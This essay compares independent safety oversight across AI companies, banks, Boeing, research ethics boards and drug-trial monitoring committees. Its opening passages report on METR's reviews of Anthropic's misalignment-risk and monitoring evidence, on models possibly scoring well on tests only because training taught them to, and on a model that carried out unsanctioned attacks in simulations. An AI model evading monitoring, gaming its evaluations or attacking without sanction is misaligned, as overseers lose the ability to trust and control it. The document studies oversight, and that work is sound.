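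Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, because the models were not yet capable enough to do much harm, whatever their intentions. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

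This is a substantial result for a fairly quick review of one document. It suggests that a company's private evidence can change an expert's judgement even if the expert isn't embedded in the company. It also contradicts the suspicion that METR would simply approve what Anthropic wrote. But the conclusion holds only while the models' capabilities remain limited, and Anthropic's next model will be more capable.

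The first results of deeper access came on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, a threshold that is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

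More access made the assessors better informed, but the public could check less of this work than of the October review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and tell readers which kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

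There is no sign that any of these reviews delayed a release. They came too late to delay one, because METR published its findings about the July models 14 and 16 weeks after the date the findings described.

### Competence, speed and secrecy

A government with the final say over releases would face some of the same difficulties, including the need for a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test only because training taught it to do well on that test. An official deciding whether to approve a release would be guessing, perhaps with less experience than the company's own staff.

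This objection also applies to the company's judgement, because its executives lack a reliable test too. Governments can also hire people who know the subject. In September the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The institute had the skill to find this, but it did so after the model was already on sale and had no power to withdraw it.

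Speed is a harder problem. If METR's three or four months were typical, a regulator using the same methods might finish its review when the company was ready to launch a successor. A compulsory review would also delay improvements, including models safer than the ones people are using. A legal deadline would limit the delay, but the law would then need a default for missed deadlines. Depending on that default, an overworked regulator would either approve models without finishing their reviews or block safe ones.

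Control over releases would also not prevent incidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face one. To prevent those, a regulator would need authority over training and internal use, and inspectors who knew what the company was doing each week.

Even people who want more oversight disagree about how much evidence should stay secret. Anthropic holds that trusted assessors should see confidential evidence so that the public doesn't have to. Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Competing companies could then copy safety methods that work, and readers could tell a demanding assessor from a lenient one. Government inspectors might have the legal power to see everything, but if they had to keep it all secret, outsiders could not judge how well they had done their work.

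Full publication is also risky, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors do the same, and a list of gaps in its monitoring would help attackers. METR's practice of describing what it had to omit is a reasonable compromise. Readers can see how much they are taking on trust, although they can't tell from the description whether that trust is justified.

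### Four disputed points

People who favour committees, embedded teams or outside control disagree about how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and about four matters of fact.

People disagree about whether independence changes outcomes. A director or assessor with no stake in a launch should find it easier to refuse approval, but may approve the same models as everyone else if management supplies the information they rely on. Even if independent bodies have better records, that may be because careful companies are more likely to create them.

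Supporters and sceptics of the committee dispute whether people with the power to refuse will use it. Not For Private Gain reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified that besides making two formal requests for a delay, the committee had held up models many other times by asking for more data, and that the company had not pushed back. Supporters can take this as proof that the committee works without open conflict, but sceptics can reply that a company has little reason to resist a delay that does it little harm.

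It is also unclear who has stopped AI releases. Companies tend to announce such decisions in their own name, so a delay that began with a tester's warning can look the same from outside as one the chief executive wanted anyway.

Finally, they disagree about whether warnings reach the person who decides. A company can have skilled testers and a committee with full authority and still release a dangerous model because a manager between them didn't pass on the warning. In the invented example above, there were 13 more flawed releases in every 100 when only a tenth of the team's unheeded findings reached the committee than when half did.

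## Whether independent risk committees make companies safer

Banks provide the best evidence on whether independent directors make a company safer. Large American banks have had to have a board risk committee for about a decade, many had one before that, and their losses are public. This lets researchers compare dozens or hundreds of banks, which nobody can do with AI companies. They have found having a committee makes little measurable difference. A powerful risk officer who deals directly with the board may help more, though the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears.

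### How a bank divides the work

A bank's chief risk officer is a full-time executive who measures risks across the bank, such as the risk that borrowers won't repay, and warns when they exceed the bank's limits. The board's risk committee consists of part-time directors who approve the bank's risk policies and check that the officer's figures are reliable, but leave individual loans and trades to management.

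Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* describes a risk officer named Reynolds, who collects data from every part of his bank and summarizes them each month for its risk committee. He also attends the committee's meetings and speaks to its chair about every other week.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required every publicly traded bank with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee by July 2015. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion in 2018, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023).

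Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a bank's risk committee must be independent, deal only with risk and review the risk officer's reports at least every quarter. Another part of the Code requires the officer to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The officer's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. These rules let the officer take a warning to the committee if the chief executive ignores it, but they give neither the officer nor the committee a veto over a particular trade.

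For *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks. Nearly all said they dealt mainly with the chief risk officer, and none described a chief executive getting in the way. Asked how often they disagreed with management about risk policy, they gave an average rating of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That could mean that managers brought them sensible policies, or that the chairs rarely pushed back. The chairs were also describing their own work, so they had little reason to call it a formality.

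### Banks with stronger risk management lost less

The best-known study in favour of independent risk management is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012). It covers 72 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

They scored each company on six measures. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was a senior executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent member of the board committee that handled risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average committee.

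Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured a bank's risk by how far its share price fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, this was 4.7%. In 2007 and 2008, the share prices of banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis fell about 11% less on those days. These banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years between 1995 and 2010, the difference was about 13%, which would reduce an average fall of 4.7% to about 4.1%.

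The result is stronger evidence about risk officers than about committees, because four of the six measures concern the officer. The link between high scores and smaller holdings of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis was no longer significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

### Why cautious banks confuse the comparison

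A cautious bank may appoint a strong risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans. It will then lose less in a crisis even if the officer achieves nothing.

Comparing average losses at banks with and without risk committees can be misleading. In an invented example, 50 cautious banks each lose $2 billion in a crisis and 50 bold ones each lose $10 billion. Forty of the cautious banks have a risk committee, but only ten of the bold ones do, and the committees have no effect on losses. The 50 banks with a committee lose $3.6 billion on average, and the 50 without one lose $8.4 billion. A law requiring the other 40 bold banks to set up a committee would not reduce their losses, but a researcher who saw only these averages might conclude that a committee cuts losses by more than half.

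Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade and did not strengthen it any faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its controls and its losses.

Comparing a bank with itself over time controls for traits that stay fixed, but not for changes such as a new chief executive who sells the riskiest assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that these changes could not entirely explain their result, though they acknowledged that the effect of such changes is very hard to separate from that of stronger risk controls.

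The bias can also make risk officers look less effective than they are. A bank that plans to trade complicated securities may hire a strong risk officer because it needs one. Even if the officer prevents larger losses, the bank may still lose at least as much as a simple lender, so the officer will seem to have made no difference.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

The most direct evidence on independence comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), which measured how American banks' shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008. Shareholders' returns were about 24 percentage points better than at comparable banks if the chief risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points worse if the officer reported to the chief executive.

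These differences are huge, but they come from very few banks. Only 85 banks published enough detail, and of these, the risk officer reported to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six. One or two unusual banks in either group could have changed the result a lot. The finding fits the argument for a separate reporting line, but the groups are too small to show how much such a line helps.

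Aebi and colleagues found that, among all 372 banks in their larger sample, those with a risk committee did no better than those without. Among the 85 banks in the smaller sample, having a committee was associated with worse returns unless it met often. They estimated that the association became positive only when a committee met about seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

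Banks with more independent directors did not do better either. In some of the calculations, banks with more independent directors, or with more directors who had worked in finance, did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to make money for shareholders, encouraging risks that looked profitable until the crisis.

### Banks that had to set up a committee

The Dodd-Frank Act helped researchers separate the effect of risk committees from the caution of banks that choose to have them, because it forced some banks to adopt one. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared these banks with others that already met the requirement. If committees reduce risk, the banks that had just adopted one should have become safer relative to the rest. The researchers also compared banks just above the Act's $10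 billion threshold with similar banks just below it.

They found no such effect. In a later version with data up to 2018, they ran 120 calculations using several measures of risk, as they explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Having a risk committee or risk officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the calculations and significantly higher risk in 14%. The remaining 83% showed no clear effect.

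This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a committee makes a bank safer merely by existing. It is weaker evidence about whether good committees help, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues could record whether a committee existed, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but not whether its members understood risk. There were also too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to run the second comparison for risk officers. Banks in general became safer after the law passed, so some of its other provisions may have worked.

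Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention two earlier studies that also cast doubt on chief risk officers and risk committees. In one, banks that hired a chief risk officer went on to use more derivatives, perhaps because executives felt that having one entitled them to take more risk. The other concluded that the risk committees financial companies set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

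Stulz and colleagues question whether lower risk is the right test of a risk committee. In their theory, a board that trusts its figures may reasonably let the bank take more risk, so a committee can be useful to shareholders without making the bank safer. They too found that setting up a committee did not reduce risk on average.

Their later analysis does give some support to committees whose members know the subject. Banks that had set up a committee before 2010 and included people with experience of managing risk or finance had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took. Banks that acted only after the law passed showed neither benefit. But the first group had chosen both the committee and its experts, so their results may again reflect how cautious they already were.

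A more favourable study, *Risk governance*, looked at what bank boards do rather than which committees they have. It reports that following "risk appetite" practices, which set out how much risk a bank is willing to take, is strongly associated with the bank's performance and tail risk.

### JPMorgan and the figure that halved

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had a chief risk officer, a risk committee of outside directors, and a reputation for managing risk well. That year, the office that invested the bank's spare deposits lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives tied to the risk that companies would fail to pay their debts.

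There were many warnings. According to a US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses, traders in London had tripled the portfolio to $157 billion in the first three months of the year. The office broke the bank's own risk limits more than 330 times in four months.

In January the office's trading pushed the bank over its limit for "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. Executives temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new way of calculating value at risk, which cut the office's figure by about half, and the traders kept adding to their positions. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff had been copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as its designer had intended, which made the risk look smaller.

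The directors could do little about losses they did not know were coming. Their risk committee consisted of a museum president, the chief executive of an industrial manufacturer and the head of a family investment company. The office's internal risk committee met only three times in 2011, usually without anyone from outside the office. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that even after senior managers learned of serious problems with how traders had valued the portfolio, they did not promptly tell the board's audit committee.

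The losses did not threaten the bank, which made a record profit that year. But they show how a company can keep all its safety bodies and still make them ineffective by changing how it measures risk. The risk appeared to have fallen to everyone who relied on the new figure, including the directors.

### Silicon Valley Bank without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer left the role around April 2022, and the bank took most of a year to find a replacement. Interest rates were starting to rise fast when the officer left, which reduced the value of the long-term bonds where the bank had put much of its customers' money. In March 2023, after the bank announced a large loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

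Like JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank changed a measurement when it should have worried about the risk. In the month the risk officer left, it hired a consultant to report on its deposits, and the consultant judged them safer than the bank had assumed, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. The bank then assumed in its models that customers would keep their money there longer, which made rising interest rates look less dangerous.

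The vacancy probably did not cause the collapse, since the bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a risk officer. But it left the bank without the officer whose job was to challenge the new assumption. The risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. That made it a committed committee by the standard of Aebi and colleagues, but a committee may also meet often because the company is in trouble.

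Two other banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, also had separate risk committees. In *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023), the lawyer Richard Cassin suggests that such a committee may do harm because the other directors leave risk to it. Three failures cannot show that risk committees do harm, particularly when almost every large bank has one, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

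Silicon Valley Bank also had supervisors, who were meant to catch failures by its directors. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the board and management first, then its own staff, who had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about the ones they found. According to PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*, supervisors had been reluctant to be hard on the bank's managers, and the bank had kept good ratings. So even an outside body with legal powers and regular access can hesitate for much the same reasons as an employee.

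### Boeing's engineers and directors

At Boeing, the safety staff and the board were both in a weak position. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. These engineers work beside the designers and can withhold an approval that Boeing needs, which is much of what supporters of embedded teams want, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal survey, which a House of Representatives committee disclosed in its report on the 737 MAX crashes, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

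The House committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator in 2012, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Several of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the agency.

Boeing later changed who managed these engineers. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under an act of Congress reported that the change had reduced opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still punish an engineer through salary decisions or by ranking them higher on the furlough list.

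Nearly all of Boeing's directors came from outside the company, so by the usual definition the board was very independent. But in a lawsuit over the crashes, shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to the directors. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The board did not hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

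In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the shareholders' central claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, but the shareholders had drawn many of them from the company's own records.

Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. Nobody died. The committee had more than four years before the accident to find out whether the factory's checks worked, though directors cannot be expected to find missing bolts themselves.

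### What courts require of directors

In the Boeing decision, the court relied on a duty of oversight that Delaware courts have recognised since 1996. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they set one up but knowingly ignore the problems it reveals.

For years, shareholders almost never won lawsuits accusing directors of failing to monitor risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to get past the first stage. Shareholders had sued over a listeria outbreak that killed three people and was spread by products from Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no schedule for discussing the subject. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor "mission critical"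 risks, which plainly include food safety at a company that makes only ice cream.

Boeing's directors settled their case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with safety experience and to create an ombudsman's office for the engineers who act for the FAA.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations, and their shareholders could argue that the safety of powerful models is just as central to their business. If a court agreed, the duty of oversight would require directors to ask for regular safety reports. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that senior executives have this duty too, so a head of safety who hid a serious warning from the board might also be liable.

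But the duty concerns only whether directors tried to find out about risks, so a board that read a worrying test result, discussed it honestly and approved the release would usually be safe from such a claim. Courts are also much more willing to apply the duty to breaches of the law than to bad business risks. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. Laws such as California's SB 53 may therefore help hold directors of AI companies to account, because they turn some safety failures into breaches of the law.

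### What carries over to AI companies

The most useful lesson for AI companies comes from how JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank measured risk. Both switched to a model that showed less risk when the old one's results would have called for action. An AI company could do the same by changing its tests for dangerous abilities just after an AI model has crossed a threshold. The new test might well be better, but someone outside the team that wants the release should have to approve the change, and the directors should see the results under both methods.

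The evidence on reporting lines is thin, but it supports the common-sense case for letting risk officers report directly to a board committee. OpenAI could give the chair of its Safety Advisory Group a direct line to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), as bank risk officers have to their board's risk committee. This would require few resources, and the directors should be told immediately if the chair's post becomes vacant.

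The finding that compulsory committees do not reduce risk applies less well to AI companies. Bank committees mostly oversee policies, while the SSC can halt a release, and nobody has tested that power across hundreds of banks. Banks also make money by taking risks, so a good committee may sensibly allow more of them. Most of the studies measure outcomes for shareholders, who gain when a risk pays off, but if an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would own no shares in its developer.

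Banks also answer to supervisors, who inspect them regularly, read the minutes of their risk committees and can order changes. The chairs Stulz and colleagues interviewed spent about half of their meeting time on regulators' requirements. If a new committee adds little at a bank because supervisors already demand much of what it would ask for, one at an AI company could achieve more. But bank directors may also get straight answers partly because managers know an examiner may ask the same question next month, and directors of an AI company would have to get those answers without that pressure.

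## Whether research ethics boards use their power to refuse

A research ethics committee can block a particular experiment, unlike a bank's risk committee, which cannot block individual trades. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and researchers generally need an IRB's approval before they test a drug on people or use federal money to study people. Ethics committees rarely refuse outright. They much more often make researchers change their plans, and nobody has established how much safer this makes participants.

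### A veto written into federal rules

Congress required institutional review boards (IRBs) in 1974, two years after the Associated Press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, US government doctors followed hundreds of Black men, some with syphilis, and did not offer the sick men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, recounts this history in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

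An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and members may not review a project if they have a conflicting interest in it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), the board can approve research, require changes or disapprove it. Except for some low-risk projects, approval requires a majority of the members present at a meeting. A project therefore cannot start while the board is waiting for an answer.

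Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, the head of a university or hospital can reject a project that the IRB has approved but cannot approve one that it has not, which gives the board a veto within the institution. The board can also suspend or end its approval after work has begun if researchers break its requirements or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, according to the Code's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*. It must then promptly report its reasons to the researcher, the institution and the head of the government department concerned.

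### How often committees refuse

The United States has no national figures on how IRBs decide. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review of the evidence, found that nobody had a system for collecting them. Other countries have better records of similar committees' decisions.

In Australia, 178 ethics committees considered 13,425 new proposals in 2024 and finally refused 161 of them, or about 1%. They approved 89% within the year. The committees register with the National Health and Medical Research Council, and these figures come from its survey, the *Report on the Activity of Human Research Ethics Committees and Certified Institutions*.

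English committees refused drug trials a little more often. The Health Research Authority (HRA) reports that 27 of 608 trials (4%) ended with an unfavourable opinion in the year to March 2024. Committees cannot approve a drug trial at the first review, because the applicant receives the final opinion together with the medicines regulator's decision. They can approve other kinds of study at the first review, but in 70% of those cases they first asked for changes or more information.

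Most studies of single committees found that they rarely rejected proposals but often asked for changes. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that an Italian committee rejected 20 of 822 proposals between 2014 and 2018 and asked for revisions to 45.5%. According to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, a Thai university's committee rejected 2% of clinical studies between 2010 and 2013 and approved 85% after requesting revisions. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* found no rejections among 138 applications, although the committee asked for improvements to 62.

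One far stricter board did not approve 56 of 215 proposals (26%) over five years, according to *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*. So this kind of review doesn't always lead to a low refusal rate.

Researchers wait longer when a committee requests changes. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* reports that, in a sample of 25 committees in 1994, the median proposal took 16 days if approved unchanged, 27 days if the committee wanted minor changes and 48 days if it wanted major ones. The median for full reviews in England in 2023–24 was 30 days. By 2025–26, English committees were giving every drug trial a final opinion within 60 days, according to the HRA's *Performance report*. These reviews were much faster than METR's reviews of Anthropic's models, but an ethics committee judges a written plan and doesn't have to run its own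 tests.

### What a low refusal rate can hide

If a committee refuses only one proposal in a hundred, it may be approving almost anything, or applicants may never submit proposals they expect it to refuse.

Some evidence suggests that review can be weak. A 1996 GAO report found that some IRBs spent only a minute or two on each review. In Australia, 95 of the 178 committees made decisions at one or more meetings in 2024 without a required kind of member, such as a lawyer or community representative. At 18 of these committees, the chair was not satisfied that the members present had considered the absent members' views.

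Refusal rates can also leave out bad proposals that someone stopped earlier. In the Israeli military, a preparatory stage removed 13 proposals with insurmountable flaws between 2013 and 2015, before the IRB saw them. The IRB then rejected 19 of the 329 it considered, or about 6%, according to *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*. Together, the two stages stopped about 9% of submitted proposals. Neither figure includes proposals that researchers abandoned before submitting them.

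The changes that committees demand are more informative than how often they demand them, because a committee could send back every proposal and still correct only the paperwork. The Italian committee asked for revisions mainly over legal and administrative points, the information for patients, consent and privacy. The Thai committee commented on the methods of more than 90% of clinical studies and on the sample size of about half. Sample size matters for safety as well as for science, because a trial too small to answer its question exposes people to risk needlessly.

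The share of proposals needing revision at the Italian committee rose from 21% in 2014 to 57% in 2018. It should have fallen if applicants were learning what the committee wanted, but the rise doesn't rule out learning, because the committee may have become stricter or its growing caseload may have brought in less experienced applicants. At the strict board with the 26% refusal rate, researchers from its own organisation did significantly worse than outsiders, although they should have known the board's expectations best. This counts against the suspicion that boards go easy on colleagues.

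To measure how much applicants adjust their plans in advance, someone would have to see the plans they made before they thought about the committee. This could be possible in a country that extended ethics review to a new field, if researchers there had kept their earlier plans. If plans became safer as soon as review was compulsory, before any committee had commented on them, the threat of refusal would be a likely cause. A simpler test is to send a committee a proposal it ought to refuse.

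### The invented device

In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators sent a fake research plan to three commercial IRBs, which review other organisations' research for a fee. The investigators had invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. Kutz (2009) described the test to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

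One IRB unanimously approved the plan to test the device after minor edits, such as simpler language in the consent form. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Nobody at the IRB checked the FDA's public database or asked for proof of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. According to the minutes, the members thought the device was "probably very safe".

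The other two IRBs asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One asked for the animal test results, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. When the GAO later phoned, a member of one board said the plan was the riskiest he had ever seen at that board.

According to ProPublica, the IRB that approved the device was Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast later agreed to stop taking new studies of FDA-regulated products, and then closed.

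The test shows that a board's power to refuse is of little use if its members believe whatever the applicant tells them. A sample of three boards is too small to give a failure rate, especially since the investigators picked boards that required little initial paperwork. The test also doesn't show that commercial boards are worse than university ones, because the two that rejected the plan were commercial too.

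An applicant may also be able to try another board. Suppose each board has a one-in-three chance of wrongly approving a dangerous plan, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can go to three boards in turn has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of getting approval. The FDA considered making applicants disclose earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006.

The investigators also found it easy to set up their own IRB. They registered an imaginary one with the federal health department and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The department had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and related applications a month, and they did not check whether the information submitted was true.

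Commercial boards have since become more important. The GAO found that their share of research on experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, some involving private equity, reduced the number of these boards. Some policymakers worry that such boards put revenue before safety. Universities also have a conflict of interest, because they want the grants their researchers bring in.

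Federal inspectors are unlikely to catch a careless board quickly. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and at that rate it would need about 17 years to inspect each of the country's roughly 2,300 boards once. The health department's own office aims for three or four routine inspections a year.

### Different answers to the same plan

Even careful boards can disagree about the same study. One American research team sent a genetic study of cystic fibrosis to 31 IRBs. Seven considered the risk minimal and allowed a quick review, while the other 24 held a full one. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, which describes this case, also describes two other studies that went to 35 boards after the coordinating centres' own boards had approved them. The 35 boards took between 0 and 139 days to reach a final decision, with a median of 38.5. The 2011 review of the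 evidence found that boards reviewing identical plans sometimes demanded conflicting changes.

Laura Stark, a historian of medicine who studied three IRBs closely, attributes disagreements between boards to precedent rather than carelessness. Boards tend to follow their own past decisions, much as judges do, so two boards can each be consistent and still disagree. Stark presented this argument at a federal webinar summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). Following precedent makes a board more predictable for researchers but not necessarily right, and patients at two hospitals may still get different protection in the same trial.

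Since 2020, studies funded by the US health department and conducted at several American institutions have had to use a single IRB. This prevents contradictory demands, but it also means that no other board can catch a danger that board misses.

None of these findings shows how well IRBs protect people. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (Resnik, 2015) points out that studies of boards' speed, staffing and consistency cannot show this unless they also measure what happens to research subjects. The GAO found in 2023 that neither federal agency responsible for IRBs had assessed their effectiveness, and as of the webinar the following year, there was still no validated way to do so.

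Luke Gelinas, who chairs boards at the commercial IRB company Advarra, argued at the webinar that counting injuries would be a misleading way to judge boards, because a patient can die in a trial that a careful board approved, and a careless board can be lucky. He would ask instead whether what the board knew at the time justified the approval. This test is fairer to boards, but it would excuse a board that, like Coast, knew little because it asked few questions.

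### Advice that companies follow

Many large clinical trials also have a data monitoring committee, which examines the results while the trial is running. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians who do not work for the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial). They recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor can usually reject this advice, so the committee has less formal authority than an IRB, but sponsors normally stop a trial when the committee recommends it.

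In late 2006 the drug company Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients. Half took it with an established cholesterol drug, and half took the established drug alone. On Saturday 2 December, the trial's monitoring committee reported that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on torcetrapib, and its chief executive had praised it to investors that week, but the company ended the trial the same day and gave up the drug. Its shares fell by more than 10% on Monday.

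Pfizer was in a poor position to dispute the monitoring committee's advice. In such a trial, patients, doctors and the sponsor's managers normally do not know who is taking which drug, and only the committee and the statisticians who assist it see the results for each group, so the company has no analysis of its own to compare with the advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has real authority because it has information that the people with the formal right to decide lack.

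The sponsor and the committee also usually agree in advance how large a difference would justify stopping. The standard has to be strict because the committee looks at the data repeatedly. If it checked five times and used the usual 5% test each time, a drug with no effect would have about a 14% chance of appearing to work or do harm at least once. If torcetrapib had made no difference to deaths, a single comparison would show a gap as wide as the trial's 82 to 51 less than 1% of the time.

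Ignoring the advice would also be dangerous for the company, because it would be asking patients to keep taking a drug after independent experts had warned it in writing that the drug might be killing them. The families of patients who died later would have a strong case in court. IRBs could also suspend their approval and regulators could step in, which is partly why the committee can do without a veto.

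The committees' recommendations are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how often sponsors reject them. But Pfizer stopped within a day, even though few companies will ever have a stronger commercial reason to continue.

### Ethics review in computing

IRBs do not cover much of the harm that computing research might cause. They protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A team could develop a better way to track people from public photographs without an IRB discussing how a police state might use it.

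Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to deal with such risks. The university's institute for AI research agreed to hold back grants until applicants completed the review. Applicants had to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several fields read each statement and could ask for further discussion or changes.

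The computer scientist Michael Bernstein and other founders of the review published an evaluation of its first year in 2021. The panel considered 41 proposals, 35 of them for small "seed" grants. It asked for more work on ten of the 35 and eventually let all of them go ahead. Of 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 thought the review had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again.

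These results are encouraging for a process that refused nobody, but they rest on researchers' own accounts, collected by the people who designed the review. The researchers were all willing to return, which may mean that the panel was helpful or that it asked for little. The timing and the money probably helped, because researchers can change a plan more easily before work starts and have a good reason to answer the panel's questions if they receive the grant only afterwards.

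Facebook began to review its research more strictly after the published results of one experiment caused an outcry in June 2014. For a week in January 2012, it had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, without asking for their specific consent, to find out whether emotions spread between people online. Some saw fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. A Cornell University professor had worked on the study, but Cornell's IRB had decided it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the professor had seen only the results. The federal rules did not apply to Facebook's privately funded work.

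That October the company announced new guidelines and a review panel. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the system in a 2016 article. Specially trained managers reviewed research proposals first and referred the more sensitive ones to a group of employees from several fields, including law, privacy and policy. The group could draw on knowledge of Facebook's products that an outside board would lack. Facebook had copied the IRB's procedure, but the group lacked an IRB's independence and legal force because managers decided which proposals reached it, its members worked for the company, and no law required its approval.

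### Where the comparison with AI releases fails

An IRB decides whether an experiment may begin, while the FDA decides whether a company may sell the resulting drug in the United States. Releasing an AI model is more like selling a drug than starting an experiment, so an AI company's closest equivalent to an IRB would be a body that approves training runs and hazardous tests.

The people at risk are different too. Patients in a trial have usually agreed to take part and can drop out, but if someone used an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients would not have agreed to that risk. An AI safety committee that copied the IRB's terms of reference would have to leave out this kind of harm, which AI companies' policies on severe risk are mainly meant to prevent.

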